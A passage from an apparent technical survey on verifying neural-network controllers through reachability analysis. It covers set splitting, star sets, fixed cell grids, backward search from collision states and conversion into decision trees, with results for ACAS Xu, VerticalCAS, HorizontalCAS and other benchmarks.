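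A verifier can also split on a neuron, as in the case-split trees described earlier. Akinwande and colleagues describe several ways to choose the neuron. One quickly estimates how much splitting each undecided ReLU would tighten the bound. The default in alpha-beta-CROWN uses these estimates to make a shortlist, then computes actual bounds for the neurons on it. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the neuron. The agent starts by imitating existing rules. It receives a small penalty if its split soon lets the verifier discard cases and a larger one if the split forces an exhaustive search.

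All these splits are made while analyzing one network at one control step. If the tree keeps only the resulting list of commands, the splits cannot restore the information about which states lead to which commands.

### Cutting a set at the decision boundary

The analysis must keep the pieces as separate nodes to preserve that link. In the one-dimensional example, the root $[-0.2, 0.2]$ with command $-1$ straddles the boundary at zero. Splitting it there gives two roots, $[-0.2, 0)$ and $[0, 0.2]$, each with its own tree.

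| Depth | Tree from the left piece | Tree from the right piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.2, 0) with −1 | [0, 0.2] with −1 |
| 1 | [−1.2, −1) with +1 | [−1, −0.8] with −1 |
| 2 | [−0.2, 0) with +1 | [−2, −1.8] with +1 |
| 3 | [0.8, 1) with +1 | [−1, −0.8] with +1 |
| 4 | [1.8, 2) with −1 | [0, 0.2] with +1 |
| 5 | [0.8, 1) with −1 | [1, 1.2] with −1 |
| 6 | [−0.2, 0) with −1 | [0, 0.2] with −1 |

Neither tree branches, and both return to their roots after six steps, so a containment check proves safety for all time with 12 nodes. The proof also holds if every position at or below −2.1 is unsafe, a case in which the uncut tree failed at depth 2.

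The result depends on cutting exactly at zero. If the left piece included zero, the analysis would have to follow both commands from that point. A cut at −0.1 would leave [−0.1, 0.2] straddling the boundary. Repeated halving might never cut at zero, in which case each round would leave a smaller straddling piece that still branches.

One cut is enough here because the plant moves in whole units, so a later box can meet the boundary only at a point that came from zero. In ACAS Xu, however, a boundary that matters at the tenth step generally corresponds to a different surface in the starting set from one that matters at the first. Preventing all branching would require splitting the starting set into at least one piece for every command sequence the controller can actually issue. Cutting cannot reduce that number because it removes only the paths that no trajectory follows.

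For a decision-tree controller, the cuts are easy to find, and *VESPA* divides each box into at most one piece per leaf. A neural network's decision boundaries are usually slanted, and no finite number of axis-aligned boxes can follow a slanted boundary exactly.

### How star sets keep the link

Star sets can follow slanted boundaries. Each state in a star set has the form $s = c + V\alpha$, with the basis vectors as the columns of $V$. To keep only the states on one side of a flat boundary, $g \cdot s \le h$, the analysis substitutes for $s$ and adds the resulting constraint on the coefficients $\alpha$:

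$$(g^{\top}V)\,\alpha \le h - g \cdot c.$$

The root [−0.2, 0.2] has centre 0, the single basis vector 0.2, and $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. The controller selects +1 when $x \le 0$, which adds the constraint $\alpha \le 0$. Meanwhile, the plant moves one unit left, which changes the centre to −1 but not the constraint. The result is [−1.2, −1], the correct set for the command +1 except that it includes the tie at its right end. A constraint on $\alpha$ stays valid while the plant moves, so each command remains linked to the states for which it was selected, even though the controller applies it one step late.

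A ReLU network's scores are linear functions of the state only where each ReLU stays active or stays inactive, so an exact analysis must also cut the star wherever a neuron's sum changes sign. Within each piece, "this command has the best score" becomes a list of linear constraints (four for ACAS Xu), and the analysis keeps the part of the piece that satisfies them. If the plant's motion is linear and the analysis computes it exactly, a value of $\alpha$ that reaches an unsafe state also identifies the starting state, so a failed proof gives a real counterexample.

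These cuts can produce more sets than there are commands. In the two-score network above, the ReLU's sum changes sign at −2 and the command changes at 0, so exact analysis splits the box [−2.5, 0.5] into [−2.5, −2], [−2, 0] and [0, 0.5]. The first two lead to the same command. If $k$ ReLUs have sums that change sign within a set, they can divide it into as many as $2^k$ pieces, though many of the on/off combinations are usually impossible.

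The repetition compounds over the control steps. In the example from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, each set has two successors, one for each advisory, which gives 512 sets at step 10. With three successors per set, there would be $3^9 = 19{,}683$. The analysis could join the pieces that share a command, but this would lose precision, as joining usually does. The nnenum verifier limits the problem by using exact analysis only where its quick bounds leave more than one possible advisory.

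### Ten ACAS Xu encounters

In the closed-loop ACAS Xu study described above, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied star sets to five networks and the switching between them. Both nnenum and NNV proved all ten encounters safe.

The intruder never manoeuvres. In seven encounters it approaches from one side, two others are tail chases, and one is head-on. Apart from the head-on case, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because traffic in opposite directions normally keeps at least 1,000 ft of vertical separation. In the head-on case and the tail chases, the aircraft would meet after 100 seconds (50 control steps, at one decision every two seconds) if neither turned.

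nnenum averaged 172 seconds per encounter and NNV averaged 39 hours, so all ten encounters would take about 29 minutes with nnenum and 16 days with NNV. The paper's conclusion gives the difference as about four orders of magnitude, but its averages differ by a factor of about 820, or nearly three orders of magnitude. The share of the gap that comes from splitting is unknown, because the tools also model the plant differently and no test combined one tool's splitting with the other's plant model.

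Tighter network bounds cannot remove every branch, because the controller may issue different commands from different parts of the starting area. In one tail chase, for example, the ownship closes on an intruder flying at only 60 ft/s. The ownship turns left if it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left of the centre line, and right otherwise.

The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations of each encounter in both tools. In eight encounters, the ownship's positions agreed to within about a foot. In the other tail chase, where the intruder comes from behind, they differed sideways by 243 ft on average and by up to 1,100 ft. In the head-on encounter, the average difference was 72 ft. Simulation involves no over-approximation, so the tools' versions of these two encounters must differ slightly. Small numerical differences near a decision boundary may have changed an advisory. Both tools found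 the aircraft much more than 500 ft apart, so the discrepancy is unlikely to affect the verdicts, but it shows how sensitive a switching controller can be.

Another weakness is that nnenum's linear model introduces an error for which the paper gives no guaranteed bound. Only the ownship's position is uncertain at the start, so any fixed sequence of commands shifts the whole set without changing its shape. The error comes from converting positions into the distance and angle that the network takes as inputs. Suppose the intruder is 43,736 ft directly ahead of the middle of an area 10,000 ft wide. A linear model built around the middle gives the same distance everywhere, but the true distance from either end is about 285 ft greater. For a set a quarter as wide, the error is only 18 ft, so splitting helps here too.

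The researchers estimate that nnenum takes as much time as running 0.13 simulations per square foot of the starting area, or about 520,000 simulations in total. For NNV, they estimate 114 simulations per square foot, or 456 million in total.

### Splitting where boxes widen

A tool that divides its starting set uniformly uses as much computation on easy regions as on hard ones. Clavière and colleagues combined a uniform grid with further splitting wherever a proof failed. Their algorithm detects that a cell is too large only after building the cell's tree.

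Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, developed a fast way to compute bounds on the trajectories from each piece of a partitioned state set. Their tool, ReachMM, replaces a system of $n$ state variables with one of $2n$, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable. One simulation of the larger system then encloses every trajectory that starts in a given box.

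The same researchers added adaptive splitting in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They start from a bound on how far the edges of the computed box can lie from any true trajectory. Without disturbances, and for a controller that acts continuously, the bound is

$$w(t) \le e^{ct}\,w(0) + \frac{\ell\,(e^{ct}-1)}{c}\,\varepsilon_N,$$

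where $c$ is the rate at which the box expands, $\ell$ measures how strongly the command affects the motion, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the largest error in the network bounds. If $c$ is negative, the system draws trajectories together and the starting uncertainty $w(0)$ dies away. If it is positive, both terms grow exponentially. Splitting a box reduces $w(0)$, but it reduces $\varepsilon_N$ only if the tool analyses the network again for each piece.

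The algorithm, ReachMM-CG, follows each box for a small fraction of a control step and uses the change in width to predict the width at the end of the step. For example, if a box grows from 0.1 to 0.102 in a tenth of a step, its predicted width is $0.1 \times 1.02^{10}$, or about 0.122. If the user's limit is 0.12, the algorithm goes back to the start of the step and halves the box in every dimension. The user also sets separate limits on how many times the algorithm may split a box and how many of those splits lead to new network analyses.

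One test compares five algorithms on a linear plant with two state variables, position and velocity, over five control steps. The network has 15 hidden neurons. Each algorithm ran at two settings, and the table shows results for the more precise one, averaged over 100 runs.

| Algorithm | Where it splits | Time | Area of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM-CG | where boxes widen | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
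| ReachMM | uniformly, at the start | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
| ReachLP-Uniform | uniformly, at the start | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLP-GSG | guided by simulations | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | branch-and-bound | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

The comparison with ReachMM is the most informative about splitting, because the two algorithms bound the plant and the network in the same way. Adaptive splitting took 43 per cent less time than ReachMM and produced a set 17 per cent smaller. The other three algorithms also use different bounds, so comparisons with them do not isolate the effect of where to split.

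The gains were less consistent for a vehicle with four state variables and a network with 200 hidden neurons, again over five control steps. With the finer of two network settings and a width limit of 0.2, ReachMM-CG took 22 per cent less time than ReachMM and produced a set with 2 per cent less volume. With a limit of 0.25, it took 38 per cent less time, but the set's volume was 23 per cent larger.

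### Branch-and-bound over the whole loop

CLIPPER, the algorithm Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, extends branch-and-bound from one network analysis to all the control steps at once. It can cut the set of states at any step, not only at the start. After a cut at step 15, for example, it computes new boxes for the later steps from each piece and checks each piece separately against the safety condition. To choose a cut, it estimates how strongly the final bound depends on each state variable and each neuron, then takes the one with the largest estimated effect and splits it at the middle of its range.

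The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. They replaced the differential equations with fixed time steps, as the organisers recommend for discrete-time tools, so the results apply to the discretised plants. CLIPPER solved ten problems, CORA eight and immrax seven. The specification is false in four of CLIPPER's ten, where "solved" means only that the tool computed a reachable set. The table gives the times for the six specifications that CLIPPER proved. CORA uses more flexible shapes than boxes, and OvertPoly encodes the plant and network as one mixed-integer program.

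| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 12 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 562 s |
| Car steering to a target | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 3.5 s | not proved | not supported |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | not supported |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust controller | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | not supported |

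CORA was faster on the three problems with a turning vehicle. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, since CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes. The same effect occurs in ACAS Xu.

A separate test measured the benefit of cutting at later steps. In both versions, CLIPPER continued until it had 96 pieces.

| Problem | Cuts allowed | Time | Volume of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
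| Car steering to a target | starting set only | 86 s | $7.39 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Car steering to a target | any step | 108 s | $5.40 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Attitude of a rigid body | starting set only | 2,272 s | $4.53 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Attitude of a rigid body | any step | 2,619 s | $2.71 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Splitting at any step made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer. The test fixed the number of pieces, not the running time, so it doesn't show whether extra splits of the starting set would have made the final set as small.

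CLIPPER did not split a neuron in any of the 12 problems. Most of the error came from the plant, and in the car-steering problem only seven of the network's 500 neurons could change sign during the first pass. A braking system with a camera-based controller has a much larger network. An earlier study of that system left 3,868 of 10,000 cells neither proved safe nor shown unsafe. CLIPPER and a simple braking argument that needs no network analysis together resolved 1,116 of them. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 to require splits on neurons.

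### Applying these methods to a finite set of commands

The experiments with ReachMM-CG and CLIPPER used only controllers with continuous commands, so any effect on command branching is an inference. Clavière et al. and Manzanas Lopez et al. tested their splitting methods on controllers with a finite set of commands, but neither group used the same encounters to compare rules for choosing the cuts.

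Smaller boxes should cross fewer decision boundaries, so adaptive splitting would probably reduce branching somewhat. But ReachMM-CG splits boxes based only on their width. It would split a wide box even where the controller always issues the same command, and would not split a narrow box that crosses a decision boundary. A rule for reachability trees could instead split a box when the network analysis leaves more than one possible command.

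CLIPPER's ability to cut at later steps looks better suited to the problem, because a set may not reach a decision boundary until long after the start. However, its linear bounds work less well when the command jumps. For a ReLU, the gap between the bounds shrinks with the box. In the one-dimensional example, the command falls from +1 to −1 at zero, so the bounds must be at least 2 apart there, however narrow the box is. Halving a box that straddles the jump therefore leaves one piece with the full uncertainty about the command, unless the cut falls exactly on the boundary. For controllers with a finite set of commands, a cut where two scores tie is likely to be more useful than one at the midpoint.

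## Fixed grids and backward search

The methods described so far choose their state sets during the analysis, so two branches that reach almost the same states rarely produce the same node. An analysis can instead divide the state space into fixed cells in advance and describe every reachable set as a list of cells. Paths that reach the same cell with the same command then share a node, and the tree becomes a finite graph. Backward search starts from the collision states and follows only the paths that could lead to them.

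### From a tree to a finite graph

With $M$ cells and $P$ commands, the graph has at most $MP$ nodes, whatever the horizon. To expand a node, the analysis moves its cell through one control step under the command in force, finds every cell that the result touches, and pairs each of these with every command the controller may issue next. It expands each node at most once, so the total time is at most about

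$$C \approx MP \cdot (c_{\text{plant}} + c_{\text{net}}).$$

The number of control steps no longer appears in the formula. Checking two nodes for containment also becomes trivial, because one contains the other only if they are identical.

The one-dimensional example shows how much the graph's accuracy depends on where the cell edges lie. Dividing the range from −3 to 3 into cells half a unit wide gives 12 cells and at most 24 nodes. The plant moves exactly two cells per step, and the decision boundary at zero falls on a cell edge, so the graph describes the loop exactly. From the starting range [−0.5, 0.5) with command −1, it has 12 nodes.

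Now let the cells be 0.4 units wide, with edges at multiples of 0.4. The cell [0, 0.4) moves left to [−1, −0.6), which overlaps both [−1.2, −0.8) and [−0.8, −0.4), so the analysis must keep both. Starting from [−0.4, 0.4) with command −1, the graph's 18 nodes cover positions from −2.4 to 2.4, although the real loop stays between −2 and 2. This still proves safety for all time if the unsafe positions begin 2.5 units from zero, but not if they begin at 2.1. The narrower cells give a worse result because their edges do not line up with the plant's motion.

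### Bounding the commands once per cell

In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analyse the network and the plant separately.

1. It divides the state space into cells.
2. For each cell and each command, a network verifier determines whether the network may issue that command anywhere in the cell.
3. For each reachable cell and each of its possible commands, the algorithm encloses the states that the plant can be in one step later.
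4. It marks every cell that touches this enclosure as reachable at the next step.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for as long as necessary.

Commands take effect immediately in this model, without the one-step delay. As in the box-based tree, the algorithm applies every possible command to the whole cell. Step 2 takes most of the time and is the only step that runs the network verifier, so a user can later extend the horizon or change the assumptions about the plant without analysing the network again.

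### The mountain car

The first test is the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car has to climb a hill that is too steep for its engine. It must first roll back and forth between two slopes to gain speed. The state consists of a position $p$ between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity $v$ between −0.07 and 0.07, and the command $u$ is −1, 0 or 1. At each step

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + 0.0015\,(u + \delta_u) - 0.0025\cos(3p),$$

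where $\delta_u$ is a disturbance of at most $w$ in either direction. The goal is $p = 0.6$.

Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to prove that the car always reaches the goal. Their analysis begins with every cell marked as reachable and shows that the marked set shrinks until only goal states remain. A cell that can lead back to itself in one step would stay marked forever, even if the real car always leaves it, so they kept dividing such cells until none led to itself. The cells became smallest at low speeds, where the position barely changes in one step, and near $p = 0.4$, where the engine only just overcomes gravity. The final grid had 341,523 cells.

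ReluVal took 73 seconds to find all the possible commands and returned 344,127 cell-command pairs. That is 2,604 more pairs than cells, so fewer than 1 per cent of the cells have more than one possible command. Reluplex took 57,360 seconds (about 16 hours) and added three spurious pairs, caused by points just outside a cell. Running the network on 100 random points took 173 seconds and missed one pair.

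Computing the reachable cells then took a couple of seconds, and without disturbances the car reached the goal from every starting state. With disturbances, the proof succeeded up to $w = 0.25$. In 10,000 simulations with the disturbance always opposing the engine, the car reached the goal for $w$ below 0.5. Part of the gap between these two limits comes from over-approximation, which smaller cells could reduce.

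### Vertical and horizontal collision avoidance

The second test is VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of the ACAS X family that gives pilots nine advisories about climbing and descending. A near mid-air collision means less than 100 ft of vertical and 500 ft of horizontal separation. The intruder flies level, and the model replaces the horizontal geometry with a 40-second countdown to the loss of horizontal separation. The analysis proved the system safe at the end of the countdown if the pilot's acceleration stays within the assumed limits, which are $g/4$ to $g/3$ for most advisories. When the limits allowed accelerations of up to $g/2$, the reachable set included collisions.

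In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) continued the computation past the end of the countdown until the set of reachable cells stopped changing, which extends the guarantee to all later times. At each step they also added the cells at the edge of the sensing range, because a new intruder could appear there. They analysed HorizontalCAS, which issues the same five kinds of turn advisory as ACAS Xu, and a new version of VerticalCAS.

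| System | Cells | Time to bound the networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 341,523 | 73 s (ReluVal) | always reaches the goal |
| VerticalCAS, first version | 3.65 million | 175 CPU-hours (Reluplex) | safe at the end of the countdown |
| VerticalCAS, second version | 653,600 | 5.54 CPU-hours (ReluVal) | safe for all time |
| HorizontalCAS | 74.1 million | 227 CPU-hours (ReluVal) | safe for all time |

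The two VerticalCAS cell counts are not directly comparable because the first includes the nine possible previous advisories, while the second counts only the aircraft's positions and speeds. With the previous advisory included, the second grid has about 5.9 million nodes, so it is finer than the first. The second analysis still ran faster, probably mainly because it used ReluVal, which was also far faster than Reluplex on the mountain car.

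All the aircraft proofs depend on bounds on how the aircraft move. For the second version of VerticalCAS, the researchers set a nominal acceleration for each advisory and allowed the pilot to deviate from it by up to $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically at the end of the countdown. This minimum fell to 101 ft, just above the limit, at $\delta = 5$ ft/s². At $\delta = 6$ ft/s² it fell to 12 ft, and the proof failed.

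The HorizontalCAS proof tolerated much less uncertainty. It assumes that the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and turns at exactly the advised rate, while the intruder flies in a straight line at 185 ft/s. Even slight uncertainty in the turn rates made the proof fail. Networks retrained to issue turn advisories more readily could tolerate 0.2 degrees per second of uncertainty. Initial attempts with equal speeds also failed, because over-approximation allowed the intruder to come closer than it really could.

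If a pilot may follow any advisory from the last three seconds, the analysis has to record the recent advisories as well as the cell. With nine advisories, that can mean $9^3 = 729$ sequences per cell instead of nine single advisories. With this delay, the VerticalCAS proof failed because the controller could repeatedly reverse its advice. For example, the controller tells an aircraft just below the intruder to descend, but the pilot follows an older advisory and climbs. Once the aircraft is above the intruder, the controller switches to advising a climb, and the pilot may now follow the earlier advice to descend. Adding a rule that allows only one reversal restored the proof.

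Sensor error makes the network analysis harder, because the verifier must consider a wider range of inputs for each cell. For position errors of up to 5 per cent of the intruder's distance, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long on HorizontalCAS. The proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right, so the modelled controller could alternate between them until the aircraft collided.

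### The costs of a fixed grid

Each added state variable multiplies the number of grid cells, as it does for initial cells. The HorizontalCAS grid had 74.1 million cells for three variables, even with coarser cells far from the intruder. Checking five commands in each cell for each of the 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries. A tree needs no cells for regions its trajectories never visit, an advantage that grows with the dimension.

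Rounding outward to whole cells can enlarge a set by almost one cell width on each side at every step. Unless the system draws nearby trajectories together strongly enough, this error accumulates, as it did for the taxiing aircraft at high control frequencies. The choice of coordinates also affects how tight the bounds are. Bounds on aircraft motion were too loose in distance and bearing, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained the HorizontalCAS networks to take $x$ and $y$ as inputs instead.

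Both papers check for collisions only at whole seconds, although aircraft can collide between checks. For HorizontalCAS, a simple calculation rules this out. The aircraft are proven to be at least 1,046 ft apart at each check, and the distance between them cannot change faster than 385 ft/s, so they cannot come closer than about 850 ft between checks, well outside the 500 ft limit. The same argument does not work for the VerticalCAS result with a separation of 101 ft, because the margin is only one foot. Clavière and colleagues avoid the problem by using continuous enclosures.

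### Searching backwards from collisions

A forward analysis follows many encounters that end safely. Backward search starts from the unsafe states, finds the states and commands that could lead to them in one step, and repeats. A branch ends when it has no possible predecessors. If a branch reaches an allowed starting state, the analysis has found a possible failure.

Backward search follows the edges of the cell graph in reverse, starting from the unsafe cells. A single search marks every cell that has a path to an unsafe cell, and all the other cells are safe. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used this method to calculate the share of safe cells for the taxiing aircraft, instead of running a separate forward search from each cell.

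When the command set is finite, each backward step first runs the plant backwards under the command in force, then discards every state from which the controller could not have issued that command. Discarding these states often ends a branch quickly.

In the one-dimensional example, let all positions at or below −2.5 be unsafe. The plant can enter this region only with command −1 in force, from a position above −2.5 but not above −1.5. To find out how the controller could have issued that command, the search goes back another step:

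- If the previous command was also −1, the plant was then between −1.5 and −0.5, one of the two critical ranges checked earlier, where the controller selects +1.
- If the previous command was +1, the plant was at or below −2.5 and was already unsafe.

Neither case is possible for a loop that has been safe so far, so the search ends after two steps. The same argument applies on the other side of zero. The loop is therefore safe for all time unless it starts in an unsafe position or with a command that takes it into one during the first step. The forward tree needed eight distinct nodes and proved safety only for starting positions between −0.2 and 0.2.

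### Quantised states

Bak and Tran applied backward search to the public ACAS Xu networks over their entire operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. Rounding let them avoid network verification.

Input quantisation rounds a network's inputs to a finite set of values. A program can then check a property by running the network on every value in the set, whatever the network's size or type. Bak and Tran use a variant they call state quantisation, which rounds the relative position, heading and speeds before converting them into the distance and angles that the network takes as inputs. Because the rounded variables match those in the equations of motion, the program can easily list the rounded states that overlap a given set.

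Even with coarse rounding, to 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the operating range contains roughly 1.5 billion rounded states for each network. Backward search needs to consider only those that could precede a collision:

1. The algorithm divides the collision states into small sets. It pairs each set with a command in force and with one of two vertical situations, level flight or a countdown to the loss of vertical separation.
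2. It runs the aircraft's motion one second backwards under that command.
3. It lists the rounded states that overlap the resulting set and runs each of the five networks that could have been active on every one of them.
4. It keeps the rounded states for which the network issues the command in force. If all of them qualify, the set stays whole. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the set along the rounding boundaries.
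5. It repeats the process from each remaining set, and reports a possible collision if a rounded state lies entirely beyond the controller's range of 60,760 ft.

With a fixed command, the motion of the two aircraft is linear in eight variables: the x and y components of each aircraft's position and velocity. The algorithm uses star sets, so it can compute the backward motion exactly. Rounding affects only the choice of command and never expands the sets to fill whole cells, which avoids the error that accumulates in a cell graph.

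A collision in the quantised system may not occur in the original system, because the original network receives unrounded inputs. Bak and Tran therefore take one starting state from each failed proof and simulate the original system from it. If the aircraft do not collide, Bak and Tran halve the rounding step for position, speed or heading, alternating between the three, and search again.

They prove that this process ends with either a safety proof for the quantised system or a collision in the original system. In the main case, all the starting states in some small ball follow the same sequence of commands to a collision. Their end states fill a region of non-zero volume in the collision set. With fine enough rounding, one of the small sets from step 1 fits entirely inside that region, and any starting state the algorithm traces back from it leads to a real collision.

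### Collisions and a partial proof

The first attempt used the coarse rounding above and divided the collision states into 1,267,200 small sets. Within about a minute, it found collisions in the quantised system that also occurred in the original system. One was the encounter with a slow ownship described earlier. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the controller turned it back into danger.

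Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The algorithm proved the quantised system safe with positions rounded to 250 ft and speeds to 50 ft/s. It checked 3.7 million sets in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and refinement eventually produced a collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s.

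Restricting the intruder to low speeds did not prevent collisions either. In a 159-second encounter with an intruder flying at 390.1 ft/s, the controller switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, so its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input a likely cause.

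Their safety proof covers only the quantised controller. It would apply to a real controller that included the same rounding, but it does not show that the original networks are safe at these speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer's method, by contrast, bounds the network's output at every point in each cell, so its proofs apply to the network itself.

Assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight makes the collisions more convincing but weakens the proof. Checking for collisions only once a second weakens it further.

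Random simulation found the same kind of failure much less efficiently than backward search. On average, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions in level encounters, but only 0.07 when the time to loss of vertical separation was counting down. Across 150 million simulations of each type, the fastest ownship in any collision flew at 452 ft/s. Backward search found collisions at up to 882 ft/s in level encounters and 964 ft/s with the countdown.

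Bak and Tran also ran their method with the fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, using the larger ACAS Xu networks. It proved all 38,400 sets safe in 60.6 seconds. Even if all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, that is just over two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for HorizontalCAS. The two times are not directly comparable, because Bak and Tran's proof covers a rounded controller, while the HorizontalCAS proof covers every input to the network.

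### Controllers that act continuously

Fixed cells can also describe a controller that acts continuously. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues developed such a method for the taxiing aircraft after finding that shorter control steps made their fixed-frequency analysis fail. They replace the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error interval, so that standard reachability tools can analyse the plant and controller together in continuous time.

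The linear function has to remain valid wherever the aircraft may go during the time step, even if it leaves the cell. The algorithm estimates this region from simulations, enlarges it, and fits the function there. It then computes the reachable set and checks that every intermediate set stays inside the region. If one does not, the algorithm enlarges the region and starts again. The resulting transitions between cells form a graph, which the analysis can search forwards or backwards.

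The method classified 84 per cent of the cells as safe on the same grid as before. The fixed-frequency analysis classified fewer cells as safe at 10 and 100 Hz, and more at 1 and 2 Hz. In a separate test of whether the aircraft heads for the runway's centre, the reachable set for continuous control shrank to a small area, while the sets for higher fixed frequencies expanded.

The 84 per cent is not yet proven. The researchers tried to confirm the error intervals with alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum, but for about 80 per cent of the cells the verifiers timed out or stopped with an error. Most of the remaining cells passed, and a few had counterexamples that exceeded the interval by about 5 per cent. Widening the intervals by 10 per cent reduced the safe share only to 83 per cent, but the verifiers still could not confirm most of the wider intervals. The analysis also replaces the real camera with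 a network that generates images from the aircraft's position and heading.

The method relies on a continuous steering angle. With a finite command set, its linear functions would have the same difficulty with jumps in the command as CLIPPER's linear bounds. A controller without control steps could also switch back and forth arbitrarily fast where the command jumps.

### Backward reachable sets for continuous commands

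Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, compute over-approximations of the set of states that lead to a danger zone. A system whose current state lies outside these over-approximations cannot reach the danger zone within the horizon. The plant is linear, and the network outputs a command from a continuous range.

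At each backward step, the algorithm first finds every state from which at least one permitted command could lead to the target. It computes linear bounds on the network's output over that set and keeps only the states from which a command within the bounds leads to the target. The first set is often large, which makes the bounds loose. Splitting the set tightens the bounds for the current step, but the next step back needs bounds that hold over the whole set just computed, so some of the benefit is lost. Beyond a certain point, splitting no longer reduces the error.

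Splitting the danger zone itself keeps every earlier set smaller. Rober and colleagues tested both kinds of splitting together over five steps, on a plant whose state is position and velocity. A run that split only the set of predecessors, into 144 pieces, could not improve further. A run that split the danger zone into 16 pieces and each set of predecessors into nine, again 144 in total, had an error close to zero. For the same computing time, the combined method reduced the error almost tenfold. The network had only ten hidden neurons, so the gain may not carry over to larger controllers.

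A more recent method, *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), computes inner and outer bounds on the backward reachable set. It guarantees that every state in the inner set reaches the target and that no state outside the outer set does. When the target is a failure, the inner set therefore contains only states that lead to failure in the model under analysis, whereas an over-approximation may also include states that do not.

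BernBRS works only with networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. Such a polynomial stays within the range of its coefficients, so bounds are quick to compute. The algorithm splits either an input or a group of neurons, whichever should reduce the gap between the bounds most. Splitting $p$ neurons jointly produces at most $2p + 1$ pieces instead of $3^p$. On image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, the average inner set covered between 2 and 85 per cent of the true set, depending on the network and data. A baseline with similar running time found no inner set in any of 108 runs.

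The closed-loop test uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and six continuous motor commands. Albool and Shoukry linearised the simulator along recorded runs and combined up to 20 control steps, or one second, into a single network. They then computed which states would lead to each of five recorded falls. The guarantees hold only for the linearised model, because changes in the robot's contact with the ground can make the simulator behave differently.

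Neither Rober and colleagues' method nor the HalfCheetah test involves a finite set of commands, but BernBRS could help with one part of that problem. The states from which a network selects a given command are a backward reachable set, whose target is every combination of scores that leads to that command. Linear inequalities define this target, as BernBRS requires. A backward search like Bak and Tran's could use inner and outer bounds on these states instead of rounding, and the proof would then cover the network itself. The ACAS Xu networks use ReLUs, however, so their designers would first have to train Bernstein versions.

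## Replacing or retraining the controller to ease verification

The methods described so far leave the controller unchanged. A designer can also replace the network with something easier to analyse, or train a new one to be easier to verify. Either change can reduce the number of nodes in the reachability tree, the time spent on each node, or both. Most of the studies below report only total times, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

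After verifying a replacement controller, engineers can keep the original network in service if the replacement's output is always the same as the original's or within a known distance of it. Otherwise the proof covers only the replacement, which must then control the plant.

| Change | Time per node | Number of nodes | Controller the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conversion into a decision tree | usually lower | same as with exact analysis of the network | the original network |
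| Smaller network with an error bound | lower | often higher | the original network |
| Decision tree trained to imitate a network | lower | depends on how often sets cross a decision boundary | the decision tree only |
| Training on abstract states | lower for large networks | depends on cell size and joining | the new network, with its rounding layer |

### Exact conversion into a decision tree

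In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert a trained ReLU network into a decision tree that selects the same command for every input. They call the tree "soft" because each test passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid and compares the result with one half. This is the same as checking whether the sum is positive, so every input still follows a single path to a leaf.

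The algorithm starts with the whole input space as one region and applies these rules:

1. If a ReLU is active in one part of the region and inactive in another, it splits the region where that neuron's sum is zero. It takes the earliest such neuron, because a later neuron's sum becomes a single linear function only once the earlier ReLUs are settled.
2. If every ReLU is settled but more than one command can still win, it splits the region where two scores tie.
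3. If the same command wins throughout the region, the region becomes a leaf.

The two-score network from the one-dimensional example shows how this works. Its scores are $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ for the command −1 and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) - x$ for +1, and the higher score wins. The only ReLU switches on at $x = -2$, so the first test splits the line there. To the left, $A$ is 0 and $B$ is at least 2, so that region is a leaf with the command +1. To the right, $A - B = x$, so a second test at zero separates +1 from −1. The decision tree has two tests and three leaves, two of which give the command +1.

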